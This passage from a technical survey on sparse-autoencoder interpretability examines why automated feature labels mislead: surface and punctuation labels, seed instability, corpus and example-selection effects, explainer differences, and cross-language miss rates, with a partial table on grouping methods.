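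Small edits to the text can confirm the result. If changing the words before the comma stops the feature from firing, the feature depends on that context. If it still fires when a dash replaces the comma, it does not need a comma to fire at that position.

Checking whether the explainer merely named a common token requires knowing how common that token is. If commas make up 5% of the corpus and 6% of the tokens on which the feature fires, the feature barely favors commas, even if nearly every snippet contains one. Detecting small differences in firing rate also requires large samples. If a feature fires on 1.5% of one kind of comma and 1.4% of another, with 1,000 commas of each kind, the difference is much smaller than its standard error of about half a percentage point.

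### How common surface features are

No general figure exists for the share of SAE features with surface labels. The closest is a census of features, rather than labels, in *Beyond Token Scale* (Wang, Yang and colleagues, 2026). It sampled 1,000 of the 65,536 features in a BatchTopK SAE for layer 21 of Qwen3.5-9B-Base, an open model. For each feature, the language model DeepSeek V4 Flash read ten strongly activating examples from different documents, without being told their activation values or which SAE the feature came from.

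A feature passed if one semantic or functional concept explained at least six of the ten examples and no surface rule alone could explain the pattern. Only 172 features, or 17.2%, passed. The other 82.8% include both surface features and features with no pattern at all, and the figure doesn't separate the two.

The rule also defines "surface" broadly, to include fixed phrases, boilerplate and the names of people and places. A feature that fires only on the words "San Francisco" would count as surface, although most people would give it a content label.

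The number of surface labels also depends on the explainer's instructions. In a separate test, Wang and colleagues told the explainer to describe a topic, domain, style, intent or discourse function, and not to look for a trigger token. With that prompt, the explainer might label even a plain comma detector as a feature for formal prose. The share of surface labels therefore means little unless the prompt is known, and comparing shares from different pipelines could be misleading.

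The SAE's training target also matters. When Wang and colleagues trained an SAE to reproduce the average activation over a passage of 32 to 512 tokens, 34.8% of its features passed the same test, though nearly two thirds still failed. Averaging removes some detail about individual tokens, so this result supports the idea that ordinary SAEs have many surface features partly because they must reproduce that detail.

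### Features that detect grammar

"Surface" covers several kinds of pattern. *Sparse Autoencoders Map Brain-LLM Alignment onto Cortical Semantic Topography* (2026), for instance, separates syntactic features of GPT-2 XL, such as one for "who", "that" and "which", from lexical ones, such as one for the endings "-ment" and "-ness". A feature for relative pronouns could help explain how a model processes a sentence, even if it doesn't belong in a theme about law or medicine.

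Bondielli, Passaro and colleagues (2026), in *Parts-of-Speech as Emergent Categories in SAE Latent Space*, tested whether SAE features contain this kind of grammatical information. They used a collection of English texts with a part-of-speech tag for every word, and an SAE with 131,072 features for layer 30 of Llama 3 8B. For each of 17 classes, including nouns, determiners and punctuation, they trained a simple classifier on the features and ranked the features by how strongly they pointed to that class. They then calculated how much of a class $c$ the top $k$ features cover:

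$$\text{Cov}_c(k) = \frac{\text{tokens of class } c \text{ on which at least one of the top } k \text{ features fires}}{\text{all tokens of class } c}$$

For each class, the researchers kept the smallest group of features that covered at least 95% of its tokens. The groups contained 498 different features in total. A classifier that used only these features correctly identified the class of 89% of tokens in new text, about as many as a classifier that used the whole dictionary. When random features replaced all 498, accuracy fell to about 24%.

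A classifier can also succeed by memorizing which words belong to which class. To measure this, Bondielli and colleagues gave each word a random class and trained the classifier again. It reached 54% accuracy, compared with 88% for the real classes, and they conclude that word identity plays a minor role. Its role may be larger, because the classifier also reached 88% on the model's input embeddings, which represent each token without context. Many of the features could therefore detect particular words that happen to belong to the same class.

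Bondielli and colleagues similarly point out that a few word-specific features can cover a small class such as determiners without representing determiners in general. The groups of features also overlap. In simple test sentences, they indicated 94% of the classes that were present, but only 19% of the classes they indicated were correct.

Given these results, a label such as "determiners" or "adjectives" is believable, but one feature is unlikely to cover the whole class. A feature labelled "determiners" may fire only on "the", or only on "the" in certain contexts. The results also don't show that the model uses these features to process grammar, since Bondielli and colleagues didn't test the effect of changing them.

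### Context stored at punctuation

Punctuation can carry a lot of information about the text before it. *LLM-Microscope* (2025) tested how well the preceding text could be reconstructed from a single token's activation, using fragments of Wikipedia articles. Determiners, prepositions and punctuation marks gave the best reconstructions, while nouns and adjectives gave the worst. Determiners and punctuation did well in all the models tested, which came from the OPT, Phi and Llama families.

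However, a model may not use all the information that someone can recover from its activations. Chauhan, Chaudhary and colleagues (2025) tested more directly what models use in *Punctuation and Predicates in Language Models*. They trained versions of GPT-2, DeepSeek and Gemma to answer questions about short lists of facts and rules, such as "Harry is tall. Tall people are round. Is Harry round?" Then they set activations to zero in one layer at a time.

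Punctuation counted as necessary in a layer if zeroing the full stops and question marks made the answers much worse, and as sufficient if the model still did well with everything else zeroed. It was both necessary and sufficient in five of GPT-2's 12 layers, in one of DeepSeek's 24, and in none of Gemma's.

Much of the GPT-2 result comes from the question mark, which was enough by itself in the last five layers. The question mark is also the last token in the example prompt, where one would expect the model to gather the information for its answer whether or not that token is punctuation.

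A second experiment is more relevant to features that fire at full stops. Chauhan and colleagues replaced the activation at the full stop after one sentence, such as "Dave is nice", with the activation from the end of another, such as "Ben is purple". They asked the model whether Ben is purple. In DeepSeek, the answers matched the new sentence about 60% of the time when the swap was in layer 4, and about 20% of the time when it was in other layers. The swap also had the most effect in layer 4 of GPT-2, but it had almost no effect in Gemma.

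A feature that fires at a full stop can therefore represent the content of the sentence before it, but this depends on the model and the layer. In the Gemma version tested, the full stop had little influence on the answers. The models had also received special training for this task, so they may treat punctuation differently from the originals. None of these experiments used SAEs. The only way to learn what a particular feature tracks is to test it on commas or full stops in different contexts.

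### When the explainer finds no pattern

Commas, full stops and words like "the" appear in almost any collection of English snippets. If a feature's examples have nothing else in common, an explainer that must produce a label can base it on these. This may happen often, given how many incoherent features Meng and colleagues found in Gemma 3.

Two features in layer 17 of Llama 3.1 8B have labels that look like this. They come from Llama Scope, a public collection of SAEs, and Neuronpedia publishes the following labels for them:

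| Feature | GPT-4o-mini's label | Claude 3.7 Sonnet's label | Share of tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| 105736 | "punctuation marks and their frequency in text" | Punctuation and structure in formatted text, particularly code and academic citations | 0.068% |
| 128146 | "punctuation marks and their usage" | None | 0.013% |

The short labels can't be correct as written. Neuronpedia's sample for both features contains about 3.1 million tokens, and the first feature fires on about 2,100 of them and the second on about 400. If a tenth of the tokens are punctuation marks, the first feature fires on at most 0.7% of the punctuation marks and the second on at most 0.13%, far less than a general punctuation detector would.

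Claude's label for feature 105736 is more specific, covering dots, parentheses and braces in code, and commas after "Ibid", the abbreviation for repeating a citation. This fits the low firing rate better, but it is hard to tell what these cases have in common. The feature might track some kind of formal notation, respond to two unrelated patterns, or follow no real pattern.

The tokens whose scores the feature raises, such as "salute", "sian" and "discount", don't make its meaning clear either. The page shows no activating examples, so readers would have to collect their own to find out. Feature 128146 has almost the same short label, so a search for similar labels would probably group the two together, but it could represent something else entirely.

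*Sparse Autoencoders Can Capture Language-Specific Concepts Across Diverse Languages* (2025) includes a feature label that conflicts with the evidence beside it. The feature, listed under English, is labelled as firing frequently on punctuation marks, "especially commas and spaces", but only three of the 15 tokens listed for it are commas. The others are words or word fragments, mostly common words such as "has", "been", "the" and "for".

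Some surface labels describe the formatting of the explainer's prompt. In *Navigating the Concept Space of Language Models*, Marcílio-Jr and Eler (2026) used GPT-5 mini to label 36,864 features from layer 27 of SmolLM2, with 16 examples for each. Double angle brackets marked the tokens on which the feature fired, as in Delphi. They then grouped the features by label similarity. In one group of 21 features, which they called "Markers", 16 of the labels are about double angle brackets.

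Such brackets in the original texts may explain some of the labels, but are unlikely to explain most of them. According to one label, the feature fires on any token inside the brackets regardless of its content, with examples as varied as "un", "cold", "Climate" and a colon. More plausibly, the explainer detected nothing in common among the marked tokens except the marks. Grouping by label then collected these failures into an apparent theme.

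### Surface labels and random seeds

A surface label can be correct and still describe a feature that exists partly by chance. An SAE starts training from random numbers that depend on a setting called the seed. In *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* (June 2026), Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues trained 96 TopK SAEs with 16,384 features each on layer 7 of GPT-2 to examine which features reappear when only the seed changes.

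A feature counted as present in another SAE if that SAE had a feature whose decoder direction had a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 with its own. A feature was stable if it appeared in at least 95% of the other SAEs, and unstable if it appeared in at most 5%. About 52% of the features were stable and 10% unstable.

Qwen3-32B wrote and scored the labels. Gerasimov and colleagues then counted certain keywords in the labels with a detection score above 0.7.

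| Keyword | Unstable features (1,020 labels) | Stable features (6,547 labels) |
|---|---|---|
| substring | 38.9% | 11.3% |
| starting | 27.6% | 5.2% |
| letter | 10.8% | 3.7% |
| phrase | 4.1% | 32.0% |
| expression | 1.0% | 5.8% |
| construction | 0.8% | 6.0% |

The difference is far larger than the statistical uncertainty, which is about three percentage points for "substring" among unstable features. A typical unstable label is 'the substring "Tor" at the start of words'. Stable features have labels such as 'the phrase "no longer"' with its variations, and reflexive pronouns. GPT-5 classified 100 features as stable or unstable with 88% accuracy from their labels alone.

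This does not justify discarding every surface label as unstable, because many stable labels are about grammar or fixed phrases, and the table has no keyword for punctuation. Stable features are also much more common, so deleting every label that contains "substring" would remove more stable features (about 740, by these percentages) than unstable ones (about 400).

Unstable features mattered less to the model. They fire on about 0.18% of tokens on average, compared with 0.44% for stable features, so Gerasimov and colleagues switched off four times as many unstable features to make the comparison fair. Switching off the stable features still harmed the reconstruction and the model's next-word predictions far more.

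Although the individual directions of the unstable features differed between SAEs, together they covered much the same part of the activation space in each one, so these features weren't just noise. Different seeds seem to divide this region up differently. A theme that consists mainly of features for word fragments may therefore have different members after the SAE is retrained, even though the model hasn't changed.

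These figures are for one layer of an old, small model. Gerasimov and colleagues found both stable and unstable features in other models and layers, but the proportions varied, and they also depended heavily on the SAE's design. An SAE trained with ReLU and a penalty on summed strengths had almost no unstable features, although it reconstructed the activations less accurately.

### Features that contribute most of the activation

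Features that fire on many tokens are especially likely to receive vague surface labels, because their examples have little in common. In October 2026, Zhang and Wang (2026), in *Rethinking SAE Evaluation*, examined whether the features that contribute most to an SAE's activity are harder to explain. They measured a feature's share of the total activation at each token $x$:

$$\rho_i(x) = \frac{f_i(x)}{\sum_j f_j(x)}$$

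They averaged this share over many tokens and sorted each SAE's features into quarters, from most to least dominant. For each sampled feature, a language model used the label to rank three texts by how strongly they activated the feature. Guessing would give the right order one time in six. Across more than 600 SAEs, accuracy averaged 61.8% for the most dominant quarter and 64.1% for the rest.

The average difference is small and depends on the type of SAE. It was between five and six percentage points for TopK and BatchTopK SAEs and not significant for JumpReLU and Gated SAEs, though Zhang and Wang suspect this is because the JumpReLU and Gated SAEs had more features active at once. A low ranking accuracy also doesn't show what is wrong with a label, or whether it names punctuation.

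Some features that fire very often have a clear function that an ordinary label would miss. In *Dense SAE Latents Are Features, Not Bugs*, Sun, Stolfo and colleagues (2025) studied features of Gemma 2 2B that fire on more than 10% of tokens. To test whether these features come from the model or from the SAE's training method, they removed the features' directions from the model's activations and trained a new SAE on the result. The new SAE learned almost no features that fired this often, which suggests that the original ones reflect something in the model.

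Several types could easily end up with a surface label:

- Some features in early layers track how far a token is from the start of its sentence or paragraph. An explainer might describe them as punctuation or sentence openings.
- Others in early layers distinguish nouns, verbs, adjectives and adverbs from function words. This is a real grammatical pattern, but broader than any single part of speech.
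- In layer 25, about a fifth of the features that fire this often raise or lower the scores of many next tokens beginning with the same letter. The texts on which they fire may not reveal this.

Another type of feature seems to follow the current subject of a text, whatever it is. Two features in layer 12 have nearly opposite directions. In one text, the first fired on facts about a casino and the second on the search for a buyer. In another, the first fired on healthcare and the second on a press conference. Sun and colleagues amplified each feature and had a language model judge which feature's examples the continuation resembled. The judge was unsure 4% of the time when the examples came from the same text and 71% of the time when they came from other texts.

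If this interpretation is right, no fixed content label can describe these features, and an explainer given snippets from many texts may find only common words. Sun and colleagues couldn't rule out that the features represent something general but hard to name, and they explained fewer than half of the features that fire this often.

Labels that accurately describe what two features fire on can also omit that the features have nearly the same effect. Zhang and Wang describe two features of Pythia-160M, one that fires on "the" and one that fires on possessive forms such as "whose". They fired on 316 and 57 tokens respectively, with only seven in common, but their decoder directions had a cosine similarity of 0.74. Adding either direction to the model's activations raised the score of the same next word, "aim", in at least 15 of 18 prompts.

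### Deleting or pooling surface labels

Anyone grouping features into themes must decide how to handle those labelled as punctuation or syntax. Deleting them loses every feature that tracks a subject but fires at punctuation. Putting them all in a "punctuation" theme keeps those features, but mixes them with features that do detect punctuation and features whose labelling failed.

Marcílio-Jr and Eler group 17 SmolLM2 features under "Punctuations", nearly all described as marking the ends of sentences or clauses. Some labels add a context, such as academic and historical prose, instructional and medical text, or the names of speakers in a dialogue. In a separate group for section boundaries, one feature marks the start of lists, especially of risk factors and symptoms. It might belong in a theme about medicine, but its label begins with list markers. With only 16 top examples per feature,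 these contexts could also be accidental. The comparison of firing rates would show whether they are.

The losses may differ between subjects. Suppose a dictionary of 1,000 features has 60 content labels about law, 50 about medicine and 300 surface labels. Testing might show that 45 of the features with surface labels track legal contexts and five track medical ones, perhaps because contracts have more distinctive punctuation.

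| Treatment of surface labels | Law | Medicine | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deleted | 60 of 700 (8.6%) | 50 of 700 (7.1%) | 1.2 |
| Pooled as "punctuation" | 60 of 1,000 (6.0%) | 50 of 1,000 (5.0%) | 1.2 |
| Sorted by what they track | 105 of 1,000 (10.5%) | 55 of 1,000 (5.5%) | 1.9 |

Deletion and pooling both hide most of the difference between law and medicine. Deletion also shrinks the dictionary, which inflates the percentages for the remaining themes. Pooling makes punctuation the largest theme by far, at 30%, and a reader could conclude that nearly a third of the model's features represent punctuation.

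Removing features with surface labels doesn't remove all the surface features either, because some have content labels. *Persistent Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) includes a feature labeled "legal terms and conditions related to software licenses". Its example is the word "License" in a stock sentence that accompanies much open-source software. A label search would put this feature under law, but the paper lists it among features for local strings, syntax and templates.

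The blog post *Untangling an AI model's semantic associations* describes a similar problem in a small experiment on GPT-2 with 70 short texts. The feature that best distinguished mathematical texts from the others fired mainly on symbols such as "+" and "=", and the one for Python code fired most clearly on the characters "):".

*Do Sparse Autoencoders Identify Reasoning Features in Language Models?* (2026) measures how much of a feature's activation comes from its 30 strongest tokens. Depending on the model, layer and dataset, 30% to 78% of the top candidates for reasoning features got more than half their activation from these tokens.

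Wang and colleagues tested features that appeared to detect backtracking, in which a writer abandons a plan and tries another. They had a language model write new passages that contained backtracking but no typical cue words such as "wait". The features from two token-level SAEs detected fewer than 5% of these passages, while a feature from their passage-level SAE detected 66%. The test was especially hard for the token-level features, because the new passages avoided the words that had activated them. Still, the result suggests that those features depended heavily on particular words, and a theme called "backtracking" would have included them because of their labels.

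## How the choice of text shapes the label

Four things can bias a label, beginning with the text on which the SAE trained.

| Source of bias | What it does to labels |
|---|---|
| The SAE's training text | Determines which features exist to be labeled. A subject that is rare in this text may have no feature of its own |
| The example corpus | Determines which of a feature's uses appear in the examples, and in what proportions |
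| The rule for picking examples | Determines whether the label describes only the strongest activations or the whole range |
| The explainer's expectations | Influence which pattern the explainer reports, and whether it reports one where none exists |

Relabeling a dictionary can correct label errors caused by the example corpus, the rule for picking examples or the explainer, but it can't add a feature that the SAE never learned.

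### The SAE's training text

*SAEs are highly dataset dependent*, a preliminary report on the Alignment Forum, compares two SAEs for Qwen 1.5 0.5B Chat, a very small chat model. One was trained on the Pile and the other on LmSys-Chat-1M, a collection of conversations with chatbots. Both have 32,768 features and the same settings, and each was trained on 400 million tokens.

The researchers looked for features related to refusal, in which a model declines a harmful request. They took the difference between the model's average activations on harmful and harmless instructions, then ranked each SAE's features by their contribution to it. In the SAE trained on chats, the top feature fires at the end of harmful requests, just before the model refuses. In the SAE trained on the Pile, the top feature often fires at the end of the assistant's replies, and the next one fires on line breaks, often in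 text about chemistry. The Pile SAE also had a feature related to harm, but it often fired on words such as "bomb" and "terrorists" themselves. The examples for both SAEs came from the same chat data, so the example corpus can't explain the difference.

The report suggests that harmful instructions are too rare in the Pile for an SAE of this size to learn a feature for them. Someone who searched the Pile SAE's labels for "refusal" might find nothing and conclude that the model has no such concept. The SAE's training text mattered more than the choice of model. An SAE trained on chats for the base version of Qwen, which has had no chat training, reproduced the refusal difference better than an SAE trained on the Pile for the chat model.

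The researchers trained only one SAE for each combination of model and text, and chance can also make two dictionaries differ. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, compared SAEs that differed only in their random seed. In a dictionary of about 131,000 features for part of Llama 3 8B, only 30% reappeared with another seed. A feature's absence from one of two dictionaries is therefore weak evidence about their training texts. The refusal result is harder to attribute to chance because it appeared in two SAEs trained on chats, but it still comes from one small model.

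*Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) reports that SAEs can reconstruct activations well with much less training text than is usual, but that individual features keep becoming more reproducible as more text is added. An SAE that reconstructs activations well may therefore still produce different features to label if it is trained again.

### A calculation with legal text

The example corpus can change a label even when the SAE stays the same. As an illustration with invented numbers, suppose a feature fires strongly in 0.4% of legal snippets and in 0.1% of all others. Suppose also that its top examples are a random draw from these strong activations. If a fraction $q$ of the corpus is legal text, the legal share of the top examples is

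$$\frac{0.004\,q}{0.004\,q + 0.001\,(1-q)}$$

The table applies this to two corpora of 100,000 snippets each.

| | 30% legal text | 3% legal text |
|---|---|---|
| Legal snippets with strong firing | 120 | 12 |
| Other snippets with strong firing | 70 | 97 |
| Legal share of top examples | 63% | 11% |
| Legal snippets expected among 20 examples | About 13 | About 2 |

If thirteen of the twenty snippets were legal, an explainer would probably write a label about law. If only two were, it would probably treat them as exceptions and describe whatever the other eighteen had in common. The feature is the same in both cases, and a legal snippet is four times as likely as any other to make it fire strongly. The first label would leave out how often the feature fires on other text, and the second would leave out that legal text is more likely to make it fire strongly.

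The explainer also has no information about how common legal text is in the corpus. If the feature fired strongly in 0.1% of snippets of every kind, about six of the twenty examples from the first corpus would still be legal. The explainer might then mention law in the label, even though the feature has nothing to do with law.

### The BERT study of 2021

Researchers described this problem before anyone applied SAEs to large language models. Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues (2021), in *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT*, studied individual neurons in BERT, an early language model from Google. They gave the model about 625,000 sentences from Quora questions, two Wikipedia collections and online novels. For a sample of neurons in the last layer, they looked at the ten sentences in each collection that activated each neuron most.

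The results for neuron 221 depended on the collection. Among the Quora questions, its top sentences were questions about the meaning of songs. In one of the Wikipedia collections, they began with a date and were about historical events. In the novels, they were about characters taking things out of a pocket, a coat or a briefcase. Someone with only one of these collections would have seen a clear pattern and had no reason to doubt it. Across the four collections, Bolukbasi and colleagues found an average of 2.5 distinct patterns per neuron.

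They repeated the exercise with random directions in activation space. Two people judged each set of ten sentences without knowing whether it contained top examples or randomly chosen sentences. Both found a pattern in 80% of the sets for neurons, 82% of the sets for random directions and 14% of the sets of randomly chosen sentences. A clear pattern in a neuron's top examples was therefore not evidence that the neuron was more meaningful than a random direction.

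Bolukbasi and colleagues attribute this partly to how BERT represents sentences. Similar sentences get similar activations, so the sentences furthest along any direction tend to resemble one another. The four collections also occupy different regions of activation space, and a simple classifier could tell them apart with high accuracy. Each collection's top sentences therefore come from a different region, with its own subject or style.

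Some patterns held across collections. Bolukbasi and colleagues sorted the sentences into five groups by a neuron's activation and checked whether a given word became steadily more or less common from one group to the next. Within a single collection, this happened for 23–30% of neuron-word pairs, compared with about 1.7% by chance. It happened in all four collections for only 1.9% of pairs, although chance would produce almost none. BERT therefore has some directions with a general meaning, but most patterns found in one collection don't carry over to the others.

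### What carries over to SAE features

Labels for SAE features also depend on the corpus, because explainers too work from a small number of activating examples. Van der Ben and colleagues have since tested SAE features on four corpora, and the Apertus feature with four unrelated labels closely resembles neuron 221. That feature may be an extreme case, since a feature's labels stayed similar across corpora by an automatic measure, even where the scores varied. However, two labels can count as similar by such a measure because of their general wording, even if they name different subjects.

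The result for random directions applies less well to SAE features. Every sentence has some activation along any direction in BERT, so every direction has ten top sentences. But an SAE feature is zero on nearly all tokens and may have no examples in a corpus without suitable text. People in the BERT study also judged only whether they could see a pattern, whereas a scorer tests a label on other snippets. As described earlier, such tests can detect an untrained SAE, but not one in which only the decoder directions are random.

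Networks that process images have the same problem. Ramaswamy, Kim and colleagues (2022), in *Overlooked Factors in Concept-based Explanations*, labeled 123 neurons of a scene-recognition network twice, each time with a different collection of annotated images. For 60 of the neurons, the two labels were very different. One neuron was labeled "pool table" with the first collection and "horse" with the second. They suspect the labels differ because objects appear at different rates in the two collections. Dogs, for example, appeared in 0.5% of the images in one and 12.0% in the other. They recommend labeling a network with images similar to its training images.

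### The Pile compared with RedPajama

For SAEs, the equivalent advice would be to search text similar to the SAE's training text. Paulo and colleagues compared the Pile and RedPajama for the Gemma 2 9B SAE with about 131,000 features. On the Pile, which was closer to the SAE's training text, 15% of the features fired no more than about 200 times, half the share on RedPajama.

The features that did fire were about equally easy to label with either corpus. The median detection score was 0.76 for the Pile and 0.74 for RedPajama, and the median embedding scores were 0.69 and 0.67. Scores varied much more between features. With RedPajama, the middle half of the detection scores ranged from 0.63 to 0.85. The choice of corpus therefore had much more effect on whether a feature had enough examples to be labeled than on how well its label scored.

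The labels can differ even when the scores are similar, as the Apertus feature shows. The missing features presumably respond to subjects or styles that are rare in the example corpus, so they are also unlikely to be a random sample, and the themes for those subjects shrink.

Larger dictionaries seem more sensitive to this. In an SAE with about 16,000 features for the same model, only about 10% fired fewer than 200 times in the RedPajama sample. Paulo and colleagues take this as a sign that the larger SAE had learned more features specific to its training data. Small samples make the problem worse. Van der Ben and colleagues searched only 10,000 snippets of 32 tokens per corpus. They found at least one example for 258 Pythia features in the Pile, but for only 215 in Wikipedia. When they required exactly ten examples per feature, they lost 51% of the Apertus features.

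### What the Pile and SlimPajama contain

Many of the labels on Neuronpedia are based on text from the Pile or SlimPajama, which are very different mixtures. The table gives the approximate share of each kind of text in the published mixtures. A dash means the corpus has no separate collection of that kind, although its web pages may include such text.

| Kind of text | The Pile | SlimPajama |
|---|---|---|
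| General web pages | 28% | 79% |
| Biomedical papers and abstracts | 17% | – |
| Books | 15% | 4% |
| Scientific preprints | 9% | 5% |
| Computer code | 8% | 5% |
| US court opinions | 6% | – |
| Stack Exchange questions and answers | 5% | 3% |
| Patents | 4% | – |
| Wikipedia | 2% | 4% |

The rest of the Pile includes subtitles, mathematics exercises, chat logs and emails.

If only court opinions count as legal text, they make up 6% of the Pile, and about 20% of the top examples of the feature in the legal calculation would be legal. If legal text made up 1% of SlimPajama, which is only a guess, about 4% would be. The effect would be larger for medicine. A feature four times as likely to fire strongly on biomedical text as on other text would have nearly half its top examples from biomedical papers in the Pile. Paulo and colleagues used a version of the Pile without most of its copyrighted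 material, including most of the books and some of the web pages. This raises the share of court opinions to about 8% and of biomedical text to about 23%.

The Pile could therefore inflate themes about medicine, biology, law, patents and programming. It could also produce more surface labels about citations, section numbers and other formal notation, which are common in court opinions and research papers. A general feature for cause and effect might get a label about the causes of disease. With SlimPajama, the same feature would be more likely to get a label about news, products, travel or advice, because most of its examples would come from ordinary web pages. Specialized distinctions, such as the one between a court's reasoning and its final order, would also be easier to miss.

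Both corpora are overwhelmingly English and contain few conversations with AI assistants, so labels based on either could miss some of the same themes. For a chat model, this could obscure features for refusing, apologizing or following instructions, which may be the ones people most want to find. The Pile also dates from 2020, so a feature for modern chatbots would have to be labeled using older text about something similar.

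These are predictions from the mixtures, not measured effects on Neuronpedia's labels, but they are a reason for caution when comparing models. The Gemma 2 pages described earlier use the Pile, while the Llama 3.1 8B page uses SlimPajama, so a larger legal theme in Gemma 2 might come from the corpus instead of the model.

### The rule for picking examples

Even within one corpus, the label depends on which activating examples the explainer receives. Paulo and colleagues give two examples comparing labels based on the strongest activations with labels based on the whole range of activations.

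| Feature | Label from the strongest activations | Label from the whole range |
|---|---|---|
| Buffers | Something that separates or protects (fuzzing 0.80, detection 0.74) | Buffers, zones and cushions, or "buff", "buffs" and "Buffy" (0.95, 0.93) |
| Food | Food and meals, often leftovers (0.89, 0.89) | Words next to prepositions, articles and words for possession or quantity (0.57, 0.54) |

The weaker examples showed that the buffer feature responds partly to spelling. The label from the strongest activations would put it in a theme about protection, where "Buffy" and "buffs" don't belong. For the food feature, the explainer given the wider sample missed the clear subject and wrote a vague label about surface form. Sampling the whole range produced labels that scored better on average, but it would have moved this feature from a food theme to a grammar theme.

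The size of the corpus also changes the effect of the rule. The top twenty examples are a larger share of a feature's activations in two million tokens than in 120 million, roughly the number Neuronpedia searched for one Gemma 3 27B dictionary. With more text, the top examples have stronger activations, so a label based on them is likely to be narrower.

### The explainer's expectations

An explainer can also find patterns that aren't there. In the BERT study, at least one of the two people found a pattern in about half of the random selections. Annotators varied in how readily they reported patterns, from 0.56 per set of sentences to 1.6. Bolukbasi and colleagues regard such errors as one cause of the illusion.

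Language models also differ in the patterns their labels describe. *How Far Do Auto-Interpretation Labels Generalize* (Karne, 2026) compared labels from Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite for almost the same set of Gemma 3 27B features. Another model sorted the labels into content labels and others. In layer 16, the share of content labels was about 70% for both Claude and Gemini. In layer 53, it was 55% for Claude and 70% for Gemini. The number of features available for a theme would therefore depend on which model writes the labels, even with the same dictionary.

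Smaller differences can also move a feature between themes. Claude labeled one feature "mice" and Gemini labeled it "animals in studies", so it would fit a theme about animals under Claude's label and one about research under Gemini's. Claude labeled another feature "airport", while Gemini labeled it "airport security". The labels alone don't show which explainer is right.

### The same meaning in other languages and scripts

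If the example corpus is mostly English, the label may describe only how a feature behaves in English. Karne tested this with 300 sentences from FLORES+, a collection of professional translations. Each sentence appeared in English, in Russian, and in Serbian written in each of its two alphabets, Latin and Cyrillic. A fixed rule converts one alphabet into the other, so the two Serbian versions have the same words and meaning.

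Each version also had a paraphrase and an unrelated sentence of similar length, for a total of 3,600 texts. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote the English paraphrases and translated them. Native speakers accepted 96% of the English paraphrases, 91% of the Russian and 71% of the Serbian, and corrected the rest.

Karne used SAEs with 16,384 features and recorded which features fired at the last token of each text. Many features followed the meaning across languages. Karne measured the overlap between two texts as the number of features that fired on both divided by the number that fired on either. The overlap averaged 0.39 for an English sentence and its Russian paraphrase, compared with 0.13 for unrelated sentences. For the same Serbian sentence written in two alphabets, it was 0.73.

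To test the labels, Karne selected features that fired on both an English sentence and its Russian paraphrase and kept those with content labels. If such a feature tracks its subject in general, it should also fire on the other versions of the sentence. For each version $c$, the miss rate is

$$\text{MR}(c) = \frac{\text{pairs of feature and sentence in which the feature does not fire on version } c}{\text{all selected pairs}}$$

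The table gives the miss rates in percent for features with Claude's labels.

| Layer | English, reworded | Russian original | Serbian, Latin | Serbian, Cyrillic | Cyrillic ÷ Latin |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 14.8 | 16.6 | 20.8 | 21.3 | 1.02 |
| 31 | 9.2 | 13.7 | 20.4 | 22.6 | 1.11 |
| 40 | 9.1 | 15.6 | 22.2 | 25.9 | 1.17 |
| 53 | 7.3 | 15.4 | 25.6 | 34.6 | 1.35 |

In layer 53, the average rate for the two Serbian versions was 30.1%, about four times the rate for reworded English. For example, a feature labeled "Olympic athletes" fired on a sentence about a visually impaired Polish skier in English, Russian and Latin-script Serbian, but not in Cyrillic Serbian. Another, labeled "diseases and conditions", fired on every version of a sentence about infectious diseases except the one in Latin-script Serbian.

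The labels still partly work in Serbian. In layer 53, the selected features fired on 65% of the Cyrillic sentences, compared with about 4% of unrelated Cyrillic sentences. Serbian also had higher miss rates than English and Russian in two smaller Gemma 3 models, and the gap between the alphabets grew in the deeper layers of those models too. In the 27-billion-parameter model, that gap appeared in every group of topics.

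Karne suggests that features work best on the kinds of text the model has encountered most often. English is the main language of about 40–45% of the pages in Common Crawl, a large public archive of the web. Russian accounts for 6–7% and Serbian for less than 0.3%. A 2016 estimate put Serbian usage at roughly 70% Latin script and 30% Cyrillic. The miss rates follow the same order. But these figures are for the web in general, and the experiment doesn't separate the language model's training text from the SAE's.

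The test also measures only the last token, which is usually the full stop, so it mostly covers information that the model keeps at the end of a sentence. A "diseases" feature could fire on the Serbian word for diseases and still count as a miss. Cyrillic sentences average 45 tokens, compared with 39.5 in Latin script, which puts the full stop further from the relevant word. Karne found that the difference in token counts explained only about 3% of the variation in overlap between the two scripts, but this check did not use the miss rates.

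### Whether the label or the feature is at fault

Karne checked 60 of the misses by hand. The label at least partly fit the feature's top examples in 92% of cases, but the sentence the feature missed at least partly contained the labeled concept in only 58%.

In the 58%, the sentence fits the label but the feature doesn't fire, which suggests that the feature fails to track its subject in Serbian. In the other 42%, the sentence doesn't contain the labeled subject. For example, one feature labeled "access to resources" fired on the English and Russian versions of a sentence about flush toilets in ancient cities. Something else in the sentence may have activated it, so the label was incomplete even for English. The fact that the feature didn't fire on the Serbian version is therefore no evidence about how it handles the labeled subject.

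The proportions are rough because the sample was small and Karne was the only judge. The sample also contained only misses. Without a similar check of the Serbian sentences on which the features fired, it isn't clear whether a missing concept is more common among misses than among hits.

The difference between the alphabets clearly comes from the features. Karne notes that the ratio in layer 53 was almost the same with Gemini's labels, 1.36 compared with 1.35. Stronger evidence is that the results hardly changed when Karne included every selected feature, whatever its label. The miss rate depends only on whether a feature fires, so rewording the labels could not lower it for the same set of features. A better label could still include the limitation, for instance by adding "mainly in English and Russian". An explainer could write that only if its examples included other languages, and top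 examples from a mostly English corpus rarely would.

The way Karne selected features also widens the gap between English and Serbian. Every feature in the test had already fired on an English text and a Russian text. A reworded English sentence resembles the one used for selection, especially since Claude was told to keep names, numbers and technical terms unchanged, whereas the Serbian versions were not used for selection. A feature that responded to a subject in English and Serbian but not in Russian was excluded, and selecting on English and Serbian instead might have made the Russian miss rates look worse. Karne therefore treats the differences between languages as upper bounds. The comparison between alphabets is fairer because selection used one language in each alphabet and neither Serbian version.

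## Whether similar labels mean related features

Two features can be related in one sense and unrelated in another, so even accurate labels aren't enough to decide which features belong together. Researchers group features in five main ways, each with its own sense of "related".

| Method | What it compares | Features count as related if |
|---|---|---|
| Label clustering | Embeddings of the labels | Their labels have similar wording or meaning |
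| Sorting by a language model | Labels, sometimes with examples | A reader would put them under one heading |
| Decoder angle | The directions $d_i$ and $d_j$ | They add similar things to the reconstruction |
| Firing together | The texts or tokens on which each fires | They turn up in the same places |
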